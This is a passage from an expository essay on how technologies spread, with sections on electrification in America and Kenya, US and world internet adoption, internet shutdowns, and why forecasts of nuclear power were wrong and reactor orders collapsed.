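It is harder to say how much of the rise the agency caused. The 400,000 farms it had connected by then were well under half of the roughly 956,000 that had gained service since 1935. Private companies connected many of the others, and some ran "spite lines" to the best customers in a district that a cooperative planned to serve, in order to thwart it. Farm incomes were also recovering. The agency's effect could be larger than its count of connections, because it pushed competitors to build, or smaller, because some of the farms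 it connected would have got a line anyway.

Even with this help, only 48% of farm homes had electricity in 1945, about the level that other homes had reached in 1920. Some popular histories put rural electrification at 90% by 1945, nearly double the farm figure.

### Deaths under the New York wires

Public resistance to electricity was strongest long before most people had it. In the 1880s, arc lamps lit many of New York's streets. They ran on thousands of volts, and the lighting companies hung their wires, often poorly insulated, among the overhead telegraph, telephone and fire-alarm lines.

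Thomas Edison had avoided this problem at his Pearl Street station, which opened in September 1882. It supplied low-voltage direct current through nearly 100,000 feet of underground copper wire, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. But low-voltage current loses a lot of power over distance, so the station could serve only about a square mile. George Westinghouse's rival system used alternating current, which a transformer can raise to a high voltage for transmission and lower again near the customer. One station could then supply a whole city, but the wires carried dangerous voltages.

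An 1884 New York state law required companies in large cities to bury their wires, but most had avoided doing so. In April 1888 a boy in New York City died after touching a wire hanging down into the street, and others died over the next eighteen months. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, was working among what should have been harmless low-voltage wires when one of them killed him. It had come into contact with a lighting line elsewhere. A crowd gathered at midday and watched his body hang in the wires for most of an hour.

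Mayor Hugh Grant ordered city workers to cut down unsafe wires. The lighting companies obtained an injunction, which held for about two months. When a court lifted it in December, crews began cutting down poles and wires, and streets that had had electric light for years went dark or returned to gas. The city where Edison had opened his first commercial station had withdrawn permission for wires it once allowed, and its use of electric lighting fell for a while.

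Edison's side tried to turn the panic against alternating current. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who had help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with it in public demonstrations and obtained Westinghouse generators for New York's first electric chair, used in August 1890. Edison wanted alternating current prohibited, and he wrote in the *North American Review* in November 1889 that burying high-voltage wires would only carry the danger into manholes and houses. His commercial motive was plain, and his argument was selective, because many arc lamps ran on high-voltage direct current, which could also kill.

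No general ban followed. In Manhattan the companies gradually moved their wires into underground conduits, which dealt with the visible hazard. Fire insurers and electrical firms agreed on common wiring rules, the National Electrical Code, in 1897. The contest between alternating and direct current ended mostly for commercial reasons. Edison's company merged in 1892 with Thomson-Houston, which made alternating-current equipment, and the new firm, General Electric, sold equipment for both. By the First World War, power companies commonly generated and transmitted alternating current and converted some of it to direct current for local distribution and motors.

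From 1907, states also set up commissions to oversee power companies, which until then had answered mainly to city governments. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that escaping city control helped the companies attract investors and build regional networks. The change probably sped up adoption.

None of this is visible in the national figures, because perhaps one home in fifty had electricity when Feeks died. The panic was probably short-lived because New Yorkers objected to the overhead wires, which the companies could afford to bury while keeping the lamps. People also adopted electric light before their fear of it subsided. When the White House got electric light in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so nervous of it that they had the staff work the switches.

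### Why factories gained so late

Factories also adopted electric motors along a smooth path. Motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The benefits came far less evenly. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by 0.2% a year in American manufacturing from 1909 to 1919, and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

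In a 1990 essay, David tried to explain this delay. He wanted to know why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s, and thought the electric motor was a precedent. He relied heavily on Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which reconstructed how power had reached the machines.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and by estimates from the time this wasted between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. If the engine broke down, production stopped.

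Manufacturers began by swapping the steam engine for a large electric motor and leaving the shafts where they were. During the 1890s some changed to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A department could then run or stop independently of the rest of the plant. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so this saving made little difference to profits.

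The bigger gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work moved through the plant, and cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. New buildings could have one storey and lighter walls and roofs. A change in one department no longer stopped the others. Manufacturers reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have bought electric drives "even if they required several times the power".

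David argues that firms waited because their old factories still worked. It did not pay to scrap a sound building designed around shafts, and adding motors to it brought only a small saving in energy. Unit drive also needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Power from the utilities became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they could design them for unit drive. David calculated that the growth in motors driving factory machinery accounted statistically for about half of that decade's acceleration in productivity growth. The acceleration occurred in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

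David later judged this account too narrow, and his 2003 essay with Wright gives equal weight to the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers raised their hiring standards, workers changed jobs less often, and firms had a strong reason to get more from each hour of labour. Rising wages and redesigned plants reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each.

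Productivity gains after electrification differed between countries. British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s, yet productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Motors alone were evidently not enough for rapid growth. Japan's shift to electric power was more complete than America's by 1930, and its manufacturing productivity grew by 4.3% a year in the 1920s. Many small Japanese workshops mechanized for the first time with electric motors, so they had no layout designed for steam power to replace. That fits David's mechanism, but it also means that the forty-year American delay was not inherent in the technology.

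Some of the well-known evidence also has weaknesses. Devine relied partly on engineers and salesmen from firms that made electrical equipment. The reports of 20 or 30% gains date from 1901, two decades before the national surge, so some plants benefited early and the delay was mostly in adoption by other firms. David's calculations compare whole industries, because the census returns of individual factories no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses factory-level reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926.

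By 1919 electricity already drove about half of the machinery in American factories, but measured productivity had barely risen. No one could have predicted this delay from the adoption curve.

### Paying for connections in Kenya

It is hard to tell from American history what electricity does for a household, because the homes that got it first were richer and closer to town. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram, 2020) reports a randomised test in western Kenya. The researchers enrolled 2,289 unconnected households in 150 rural communities where the grid had arrived but most homes had not joined it. In half of the communities, households faced the standard connection price of $398. The researchers randomly assigned the other 75 communities to three cheaper offers, with 25 communities in each.

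| Price of a connection | Households that connected |
|---|---|
| Free | about 95% |
| $171 | about 24% |
| $284 | about 7% |
| $398 | about 1% |

Connecting a home cost more than $600 even when a whole community joined at once, and almost nobody would pay that much. Households that connected used very little electricity. Surveys over roughly the next three years showed no meaningful gains in income, health or children's schooling.

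Lee, Miguel and Wolfram caution that low demand may partly reflect limited credit, slow paperwork and frequent power cuts, which make a connection harder to buy or worth less. Three years may also be too short for the gains to appear, given how long American manufacturers took to reorganize. The experiment still shows that the share of homes with electricity can range from 1% to 95% in similar villages, depending on who pays. A government that gives connections away will produce a steep adoption curve whether or not households gain much from electricity.

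Worldwide counts have the same limitation, since they record connections and not how much people use them. The gaps between countries are wider in use, as Comin and Mestieri found for technologies in general. The International Energy Agency's count of people without electricity had fallen for years before it rose to about 760 million in 2022. Population growth outpaced new connections in sub-Saharan Africa, and high energy prices and public debt slowed the building of lines. The agency also warned that year that some 75 million people who had recently gained electricity might no longer be able to pay for it. The count of people without electricity has since fallen to about 730 million, roughly four-fifths of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2025.

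## The internet

Internet use in the United States has had no setback like the five-year stall in electric service during the Depression. The share of adults who say they use the internet rose from 52% in 2000 to 97% in 2026 without falling in any survey year, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). The Census Bureau found that 18% of households were online in 1997, 42% in 2000 and 55% in 2003.

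The table below compares Pew's figures with two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 80%. Both curves pass through Pew's figures for 2000 and 2010.

| Year | US adults online | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2002 | 59% | 57% | 60% |
| 2005 | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| 2008 | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| 2010 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 2012 | 83% | 80% | 77% |
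| 2015 | 86% | 84% | 79% |
| 2021 | 93% | 91% | 80% |
| 2026 | 97% | 95% | 80% |

In 2010, a careful forecaster would have chosen the curve with an 80% ceiling over the one with a higher ceiling. Internet use had risen by only two percentage points in three years, and the 80% curve had an average error of 1.2 points for 2001 to 2009, compared with 2.1 for the other curve. In 2012, more than 80% of people were online.

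*US Internet Penetration Plateaus*, an undated Techdirt post, also described a plateau. It summarizes a report that divided the people still offline into "resistors", who had access but did not want it, and the "non-connected", who had no easy way to get it. The report predicted that many of them would stay offline for the foreseeable future. Cheap smartphones probably did much to prove such forecasts wrong, just as Griliches expected better hybrids to raise the ceiling on adoption of hybrid corn.

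### Who came online late

The national figure does not show the large differences in when groups adopted the internet. Pew changed its income brackets over the years, so the "highest bracket" below starts at $75,000 in 2000 and at $100,000 in 2026.

| US adults online | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54% | 96% |
| Women | 50% | 97% |
| Ages 18–29 | 70% | 99% |
| Ages 65 and over | 14% | 89% |
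| Household income under $30,000 | 34% | 91% |
| Highest income bracket | 81% | 99% |
| Suburban | 56% | 97% |
| Rural | 42% | 95% |

The share of over-65s online rose from 75% in 2021 to 88% in 2023, but some of that rise may come from a change in method. Between those surveys, Pew switched from relying on phone calls to interviewing by web and mail. Ageing also raises the share without new adoption, as people who were already online turn 65.

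Home broadband has leveled off at a lower share than internet use, at least so far. About 78% of adults subscribe, and the figure has stayed between 78% and 80% since 2023. Another 16% own a smartphone but have no broadband at home. Among households with incomes under $30,000 a year, 57% subscribe, compared with 92% of those with $100,000 or more. A forecaster has to decide whether adopting the internet means using it, which nearly everyone now does, or having broadband at home, which about a fifth of adults do not.

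According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, up from 74% in 2025. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, 79% among men and 74% among women, and 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside.

Lack of network coverage explains little of why people remain offline. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so roughly seven in eight of the 2 billion who are offline could connect if they had a device, the money and a reason to. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income per person, about five times the worldwide figure. World adoption is still rising by around two percentage points a year, and no one knows where it will level off.

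### The crash and the traffic myth

From March 2000 to October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index lost 78% of its value. In July 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, filed for bankruptcy after admitting that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Over the same years, the share of American adults online rose from 52% to 59%, and the share with broadband at home rose from 1% to between 12% and 15%. Adoption did not even show a saddle, the temporary dip after early growth that is common in sales of new appliances.

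Investors had been relying on a forecast of intensity of use, meaning how much data people would send. In its best-known version, internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, links the claim to executives of WorldCom and its internet subsidiary, UUNet. His *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999. It reports that traffic was actually growing by about 100% a year, which Odlyzko still called unprecedented.

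Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic on the main American networks grew only about eightfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2000, which is roughly one doubling a year.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months was true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew roughly a hundredfold. Growth then returned to its earlier pace, but hardly anyone outside the companies carrying the traffic could see this, because the public statistics had ended in 1995. That year the US government retired the research network that had carried much of the traffic, and the private operators that took over did not release their figures.

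Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, calculated that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by 16 million. Even 500 million people each receiving 1.5 megabits a second around the clock would not generate that much traffic, and most users at the time had slow modems that they ran for about an hour a day. Insiders still repeated the claim. In March 2000 the head of the London Internet Exchange, where networks meet to swap traffic, said that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so. The exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

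Companies that believed the claim had good reason to lay far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and several did so at once along similar routes. Capacity grew faster than traffic. Odlyzko later argued that myths about traffic had inflated the bubble, and that long-distance data transmission would probably remain a commodity, with customers choosing on price because suppliers offer much the same service. It is hard to say how much of the damage the myth caused, because cheap capital and fraud also contributed.

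Internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year through the crash. The investors were right that internet use would keep growing, but they lost their money because they had extrapolated from the two years of fastest growth on record.

### People who stopped

In national surveys of Americans in 1995 and 1996, James Katz and Philip Aspden found that close to half of the people who had ever tried the internet had stopped using it (*Internet dropouts in the USA*, 1998). Adoption figures leave these people out. The dropouts were younger, poorer and less educated than people who still used the internet. Teenagers were especially likely to quit, and women were no more likely to quit than men. People kept going despite technical trouble when they had a strong reason for starting or had already spent money and effort on getting online.

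An adoption curve cannot show how many people stop using the internet because it records only the net change, the number who join or rejoin minus the number who leave. American internet use rose by four percentage points between 2001 and 2002, which could mean that 4% of adults joined and nobody left, or that 10% joined and 6% left. The forecasts would differ, because in the second case a small drop in the number joining would be enough to turn the curve down. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to interview the same people more than once, or at least ask people who are offline whether they used to be online.

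Pew Research Center found that 17% of non-users were what it called Net Dropouts, up from 13% in April 2000. Converge Digest's *Pew Research Center Tracks "Net Evaders" and "Net Dropouts"* (2003), a news item on the findings, reports that 42% of Americans were offline, so dropouts made up about 7% of adults, or one for every eight users. That is far below the ratio in the mid-1990s, though the surveys may have defined dropouts differently. Many of Pew's dropouts had recently had trouble with their connection or computer. Parents were over-represented, and dropouts often said they had no time.

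The people Pew called Net Evaders lived in homes with an internet connection but did not go online themselves. Some presumably had a relative look things up for them, so where to place them on an adoption curve is a matter of judgment.

In *Comparing internet and mobile phone usage*, Rice and Katz (2003) used a national telephone survey from 2000 to examine who had started using the internet and, separately, how people who stayed online differed from those who dropped out. They did the same for mobile phones.

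The sociologist Sally Wyatt and her colleagues Graham Thomas and Tiziana Terranova sorted non-users by whether they had ever been online and whether being offline was their own choice:

| | Chose to be offline | Had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the internet | Resisters | Excluded |
| Used it and stopped | Rejecters | Expelled |

Rejecters have tried the internet and decided against it, which is evidence that the ceiling on adoption is lower than it looks. People who stopped because of poverty or a broken computer will often come back when they can afford to, so the distinction matters for a forecast.

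Home broadband offers an example of expulsion. In 2013 Pew's two surveys found that 52% and 54% of adults in households with incomes under $30,000 a year subscribed to it. Its three surveys in 2015 found 44%, 47% and 45%. Over the same two years the share of that group with only a smartphone rose from 12% to 20%. The group's overall internet use kept rising, from 72% to 76%, so that series alone does not show the decline in home broadband. The Benton Institute's *Understanding Broadband Un-adopters* describes research on households that had tried home broadband and no longer had it, and discusses it with a proposed federal subsidy for low-income subscribers.

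### Shutdowns and filtering

Government permission to use the internet has followed a very different path. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned governments that deliberately cut off internet access in breach of human rights law (Internet Society, 2026). The Wire reports that the number of countries with shutdowns rose from 28 in 2016 to 52 in 2025.

The digital-rights organisation Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Armed conflict triggered 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, and protest or political instability triggered 64. Governments in six countries also cut access to stop pupils cheating in exams.

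These totals include slowdowns and blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts. In Togo, for instance, the authorities slowed the internet from nine in the morning until midnight every day for about two months, and blocked Facebook, YouTube and other services after protests. Access Now counts each exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns represent 36 separate nationwide cuts and 16 more in its Kurdistan region. The coalition that gathers the reports has grown from about 70 organisations to 366, so part of the ten-year rise may reflect more organisations looking for shutdowns.

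Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* has a much lower count, 916 events in 61 countries over seven years. About 71% lasted a day or less and 95% ended within 30 days, so most shutdowns are too short to count as reversals. But 75 of the shutdowns on Access Now's 2025 list continued into 2026.

Iran shows that a government can cut off internet access even after most people have adopted it. At the end of 2025 the country had 73.8 million users, 79.6% of the population, according to Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) notes that the restrictions began with the nationwide protests that followed the collapse of the currency, weeks before any war. After the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February, the government cut the country off from international networks for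 88 days. The monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*.

Access began to return on 26 May, when traffic peaked at 40% of its highest level so far that year, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles web traffic for many sites. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that WhatsApp still worked only through a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection around blocks. It quoted an Iranian programmer who said that people who ran shops through Instagram and Telegram "lost everything during this blackout". Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argues that the partial reopening may itself be a new kind of shutdown.

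A month later, internet service had not returned to normal. Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026) describes slower connections and says Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on civil liberties, concluded in its October report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), that the authorities had restructured the service so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms. Iran's internet freedom score fell from 13 to 9 out of 100, Radio Farda (2026) reported.

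Adoption figures may barely reflect this. An internet user is usually defined as someone who has gone online in the past three months, so an Iranian who last did so on 27 February would still have counted as a user on 26 May.

Filtering is even harder to see in the figures, because people stay online and use what the state allows. China has around 1.1 billion internet users, nearly four-fifths of its population, but a national filter blocks Google, Facebook and many other sites. Russia's government has tightened its control of internet providers so that approved sites stay reachable while it cuts off the rest.

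Freedom House has recorded a decline in global internet freedom for 16 consecutive years, while the share of the world's population online more than doubled. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1% of users live in countries that Freedom House rates "free". The ratings involve judgement and cover arrests and surveillance as well as access. Bangladesh, however, improved strongly after its government fell, and its lawmakers have proposed outlawing internet shutdowns.

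### How far the smooth model holds

The stage model fits internet adoption in the United States about as well as it could, since use rose every few years until almost everyone was online. The main reservations are that for a decade no one could have known where adoption would level off, and that many early users stopped going online.

Intensity of use grew too, but with no apparent upper limit. Traffic doubled yearly while the number of users was rising by a few percent, so most of the growth came from people doing more online. Among people who are connected, intensity of use also varies more between countries than adoption does. A mobile broadband subscription carries an average of 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. Many low-income countries still depend on 3G, which limits what people can do online, according to ITU's *Measuring digital development*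 (2025).

Permission to use the internet does not fit a smooth stage model at all. Governments have withdrawn it at every level of adoption, sometimes overnight. The Iranian case suggests that widespread use gives them a stronger motive to do so, because a widely used network is more useful to protesters.

The evidence on approval is thin, because pollsters have asked Americans about their use of the internet far more often than about their opinion of it. In 2014, 76% of American adults who were online told Pew that the internet had been mostly good for society. By January 2018 that share had fallen to 70%, although 88% thought the internet had been mostly good for them personally. Over those four years the share of adults online rose from 84% to 89%.

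## Nuclear power

Forecasters of nuclear power were wrong about adoption by as much as a factor of ten. In the 1990s, internet investors overestimated how much data users would send, but the number of users grew about as they expected.

### Forecasts and what happened

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. In 1975 its *Bulletin* listed successive forecasts of US nuclear capacity for 1980. Capacity is the most power a plant can produce. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of one large reactor.

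The table compares the list from Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* with actual capacity at the end of 1980. Capacity then was 52 gigawatts, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (gigawatts) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 |
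| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The 1962 forecast of US nuclear capacity in 1980 came closest, although the country then had less than one gigawatt. Forecasts rose as utilities' orders grew from 7 reactors in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967. Utilities later cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered. In December 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 85 to 112 gigawatts for 1980. Any plant that would open by then was already under construction, yet even the bottom of the range was 64% too high.

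Forecasts of the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 were further off. Goodman and Krymm expected 3,600 gigawatts. By 1980 the IAEA's forecast was 1,030 to 1,650 gigawatts, according to Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development*. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 gigawatts.

Goodman and Krymm compared costs as well as extending a curve. The price of oil had just quadrupled, and they calculated that fuel for a nuclear plant would cost at most a quarter as much as fuel oil for the same electricity. The saving would repay the extra cost of building a nuclear plant within three or four years. They concluded that, on economic grounds alone, nearly every large new power station after 1980 should be nuclear. They knew that financing, licensing and public attitudes could slow construction, and they wrote that several of these constraints "cannot at present be quantified". They used the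 purely economic argument only for a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 gigawatts, and their cautious estimate was 3,600 gigawatts.

That estimate was ten times too high because it combined two errors. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear power to provide close to 40% of the world's electric capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 gigawatts. The actual total in 2000 was roughly 3,400, so they overestimated total capacity by a factor of about 2.6. Nuclear power's share was only 10%, so they overestimated that by a factor of about four. Slower growth in demand therefore explains a good part of the error, but something specific to nuclear power explains more.

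Between 1980 and 1987, the IAEA lowered its forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 by about another 300 gigawatts, according to Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power*. Its low estimate in 1987 for 2005 was 503 gigawatts, still more than a third too high.

A smooth curve would also have been wrong, though by less. Wagenvoort fitted his S-curve to nuclear output up to 1974 and forecast fifty years ahead. His median for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The actual figure was about 2,500, in the lower tail of his 95% range. By contrast, 3,600 gigawatts of reactors running 65% of the time would have produced about 20,000 terawatt-hours in 2000, about eight times the real output. This comparison favors the curve, because Wagenvoort tuned his method on the histories of 120 technologies, and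 much of that data did not exist in 1974. His forecast from 1984 was reasonable, because the data showed the slowdown by then.

### Orders fell before Three Mile Island

Orders for nuclear reactors in America collapsed in 1975, according to the Energy Information Administration's figures. That was four years before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, on 28 March 1979. The accident released little radiation, but many accounts treat it as the end of nuclear growth in America.

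| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 15 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 23 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 32 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 44 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 46 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 51 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 50 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 52 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

From 1975 to 1978, American utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. The Three Mile Island accident may well have made things worse, since 71 of the 124 cancellations came in 1979 or later and nobody ordered another reactor for about thirty years. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were ordered in 2008, which Wagenvoort overlooks in writing that there have been no American orders since 1978. They started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget.

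The fall extended beyond the United States. Krymm and Charpentier count 52 reactor orders worldwide in 1974 and 9 in 1978. In November 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point against opening their first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, which was already complete and has never operated.

None of this showed in output figures, because a plant could take ten years or more to go from order to operation. American capacity doubled between 1979 and 1990 as utilities finished the plants they had not cancelled. World output rose from 532 terawatt-hours in 1978 to 1,794 in 1988, or about 13% a year, in a decade that included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1988, fourteen years after orders peaked, a plot of output would still have shown rapid growth.

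This delay also weakens Wagenvoort's account of the stall. He puts growth at about 30% a year during the expansion, then about 15% until the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and about 5% afterwards. He concludes that each accident reset the technology's path. But in the 1970s utilities had already cancelled, or never ordered, most of the plants that could have kept growth at 15% in the late 1980s. Chernobyl's effect on new orders would have appeared in output only in the 1990s. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 did reduce output at once, because Japan stopped running reactors it already had.

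Nuclear power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 1978 and almost 17% in 1988. Its share peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to 8.8% by 2025, according to *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner, takes his figures from the annual *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives much the same share. According to its *Review of nuclear energy*, the main reason for the decline is that total electricity demand grew faster than nuclear output.

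Nuclear output fell after 2006 and did not pass that year's level until 2024. It reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026), but by Green's figures output outside China was still 14% below its 2006 level.

The trend also depends on whether one counts the countries and reactors or the electricity they generate. Two countries had power reactors in 1955, 19 in 1975, 26 in 1988 and 31 in mid-2026. By that measure adoption is still close to its highest level, although nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has halved. In the United States, by contrast, the number of operable reactors fell from 112 to 104 between 1990 and 2003, but output rose by almost a third because owners kept them running for more of the year. The average reactor there produced 66% of its theoretical maximum in 1990 and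 88% in 2003.

### Why utilities stopped ordering

In 1980, Krymm and Charpentier blamed the fall in orders on "human and political factors" that had made every stage of building and running a plant uncertain. They argued that economics could not explain the fall, because nuclear plants were still cheaper to run than oil-fired ones, and in most industrial countries large ones also beat coal on cost. They saw no technical cause either, since nuclear plants were about as reliable as new coal plants and had a better safety record.

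Their argument leaves out the sharp slowdown in demand growth. A cheap source of power is worth building only if somebody needs more power. Semenov and colleagues report that electricity use in industrial countries grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis and by about 3% a year afterwards. Demand doubles in ten years at 7% growth but takes more than twenty at 3%. The Energy Information Administration's figures imply that American generation grew by little more than 2% a year from 1973 to 1983. Utilities had ordered reactors to meet growth that did not happen, and many of the cancelled plants would have had no customers.

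A particular problem for nuclear power was that plants kept getting more expensive to build. Slow demand does not explain why it did worse than its rivals, because American utilities that did need new plants in the 1980s mostly finished coal-fired ones.

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants*, by Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2007), reconstructed costs for nearly every American reactor. The busbar cost is the cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, financing, fuel and operation. The most expensive plants produced power at more than three times the cost of the cheapest, mainly because they had cost much more to build. The spread matters as much as the average, because a utility ordering a reactor could not tell how expensive its power would be.

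Most technologies become cheaper as producers gain experience. The American record in nuclear power might be due to dozens of utilities each building their own design. France's state-owned utility, by contrast, ordered long series of nearly identical reactors after the oil shock, under one regulator and with steady political backing. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 10% in 1977–78 to 70% in 1988. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, published by Arnulf Grubler in 2010, found that construction costs per kilowatt rose substantially even there, after allowing for inflation, which Grubler called "negative learning". Later work with figures from France's national audit office found a smaller rise, traced much of it to the move to larger reactors, and found that costs fell when the utility repeated the same design.

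In their 2016 paper, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus questioned whether rising costs were inevitable. They compared overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, well over half of those ever built. In the United States, these costs fell steeply for the earliest reactors, then nearly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Costs rose more gently in France and fell over several decades in South Korea.

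In a published reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during long construction, and so hides one of the main ways nuclear projects go wrong. They also objected that the early American decline depended on small demonstration plants and on reactors that manufacturers had sold at a loss to create a market. The South Korean figures came from the industry, and no independent auditor had checked them. Lovering and her co-authors answered that a comparison has to leave out interest rates because they differ between countries and decades for reasons unrelated to reactors.

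Overnight cost is the better measure of whether engineers learned to build reactors more efficiently. Full cost better explains why utilities stopped ordering them, because utilities had to pay the interest. Very high American interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s made slow construction ruinous. But both sides agree that American costs were rising well before the 1979 accident. If South Korea's figures are right, its experience shows that the rise was not inherent in the technology.

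Public opposition is harder to weigh, partly because it acted by raising costs. In 1971 a federal court ruled that regulators had to assess the environmental effects of each proposed plant, which held up licences for more than a year. Safety rules multiplied during the 1970s, and builders had to alter plants that were already half finished. Some of those changes were overdue. Opponents caused some of the delay through hearings and lawsuits, but their share cannot be cleanly separated from the rest.

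Most Americans did not oppose nuclear power at the time. In June 1976 Californians rejected, by about two to one, a ballot measure that would have tightly restricted it. Voters in six other states turned down similar measures that November. California's legislature nevertheless passed laws that year barring new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, and there is still no permanent federal disposal site. Public approval was still high in 1976, after orders for new plants had collapsed, so majority opinion cannot have caused the 1975 fall in orders.

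Public opposition mattered more later. By the mid-1980s, most Americans told pollsters they opposed building more plants. Opposition helped stop the Shoreham plant on Long Island, where the county government refused to take part in evacuation planning. Shoreham received its full-power licence in April 1989 but closed two months later without ever running commercially, and local electricity customers still paid for it.

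A sequence of causes fits the evidence better than any single cause. Demand slowed after 1973, which removed the need for many of the plants on order. Rising costs and high interest rates then made the remaining orders hard to justify, and regulation contributed to both cost and delay. After 1979, hostile public opinion made it even riskier to order new plants. France faced the same oil crisis and the same accidents, and also had protests. It kept building because the state owned the utility, guaranteed its borrowing and gave opponents few ways to stop a plant. It slowed down in the late 1980s mainly because it had more capacity than it needed.

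### Countries that decided to stop

Governments also began to withdraw permission for nuclear power outright. The results often differed from what voters had decided, because a reactor can run for decades after a vote.

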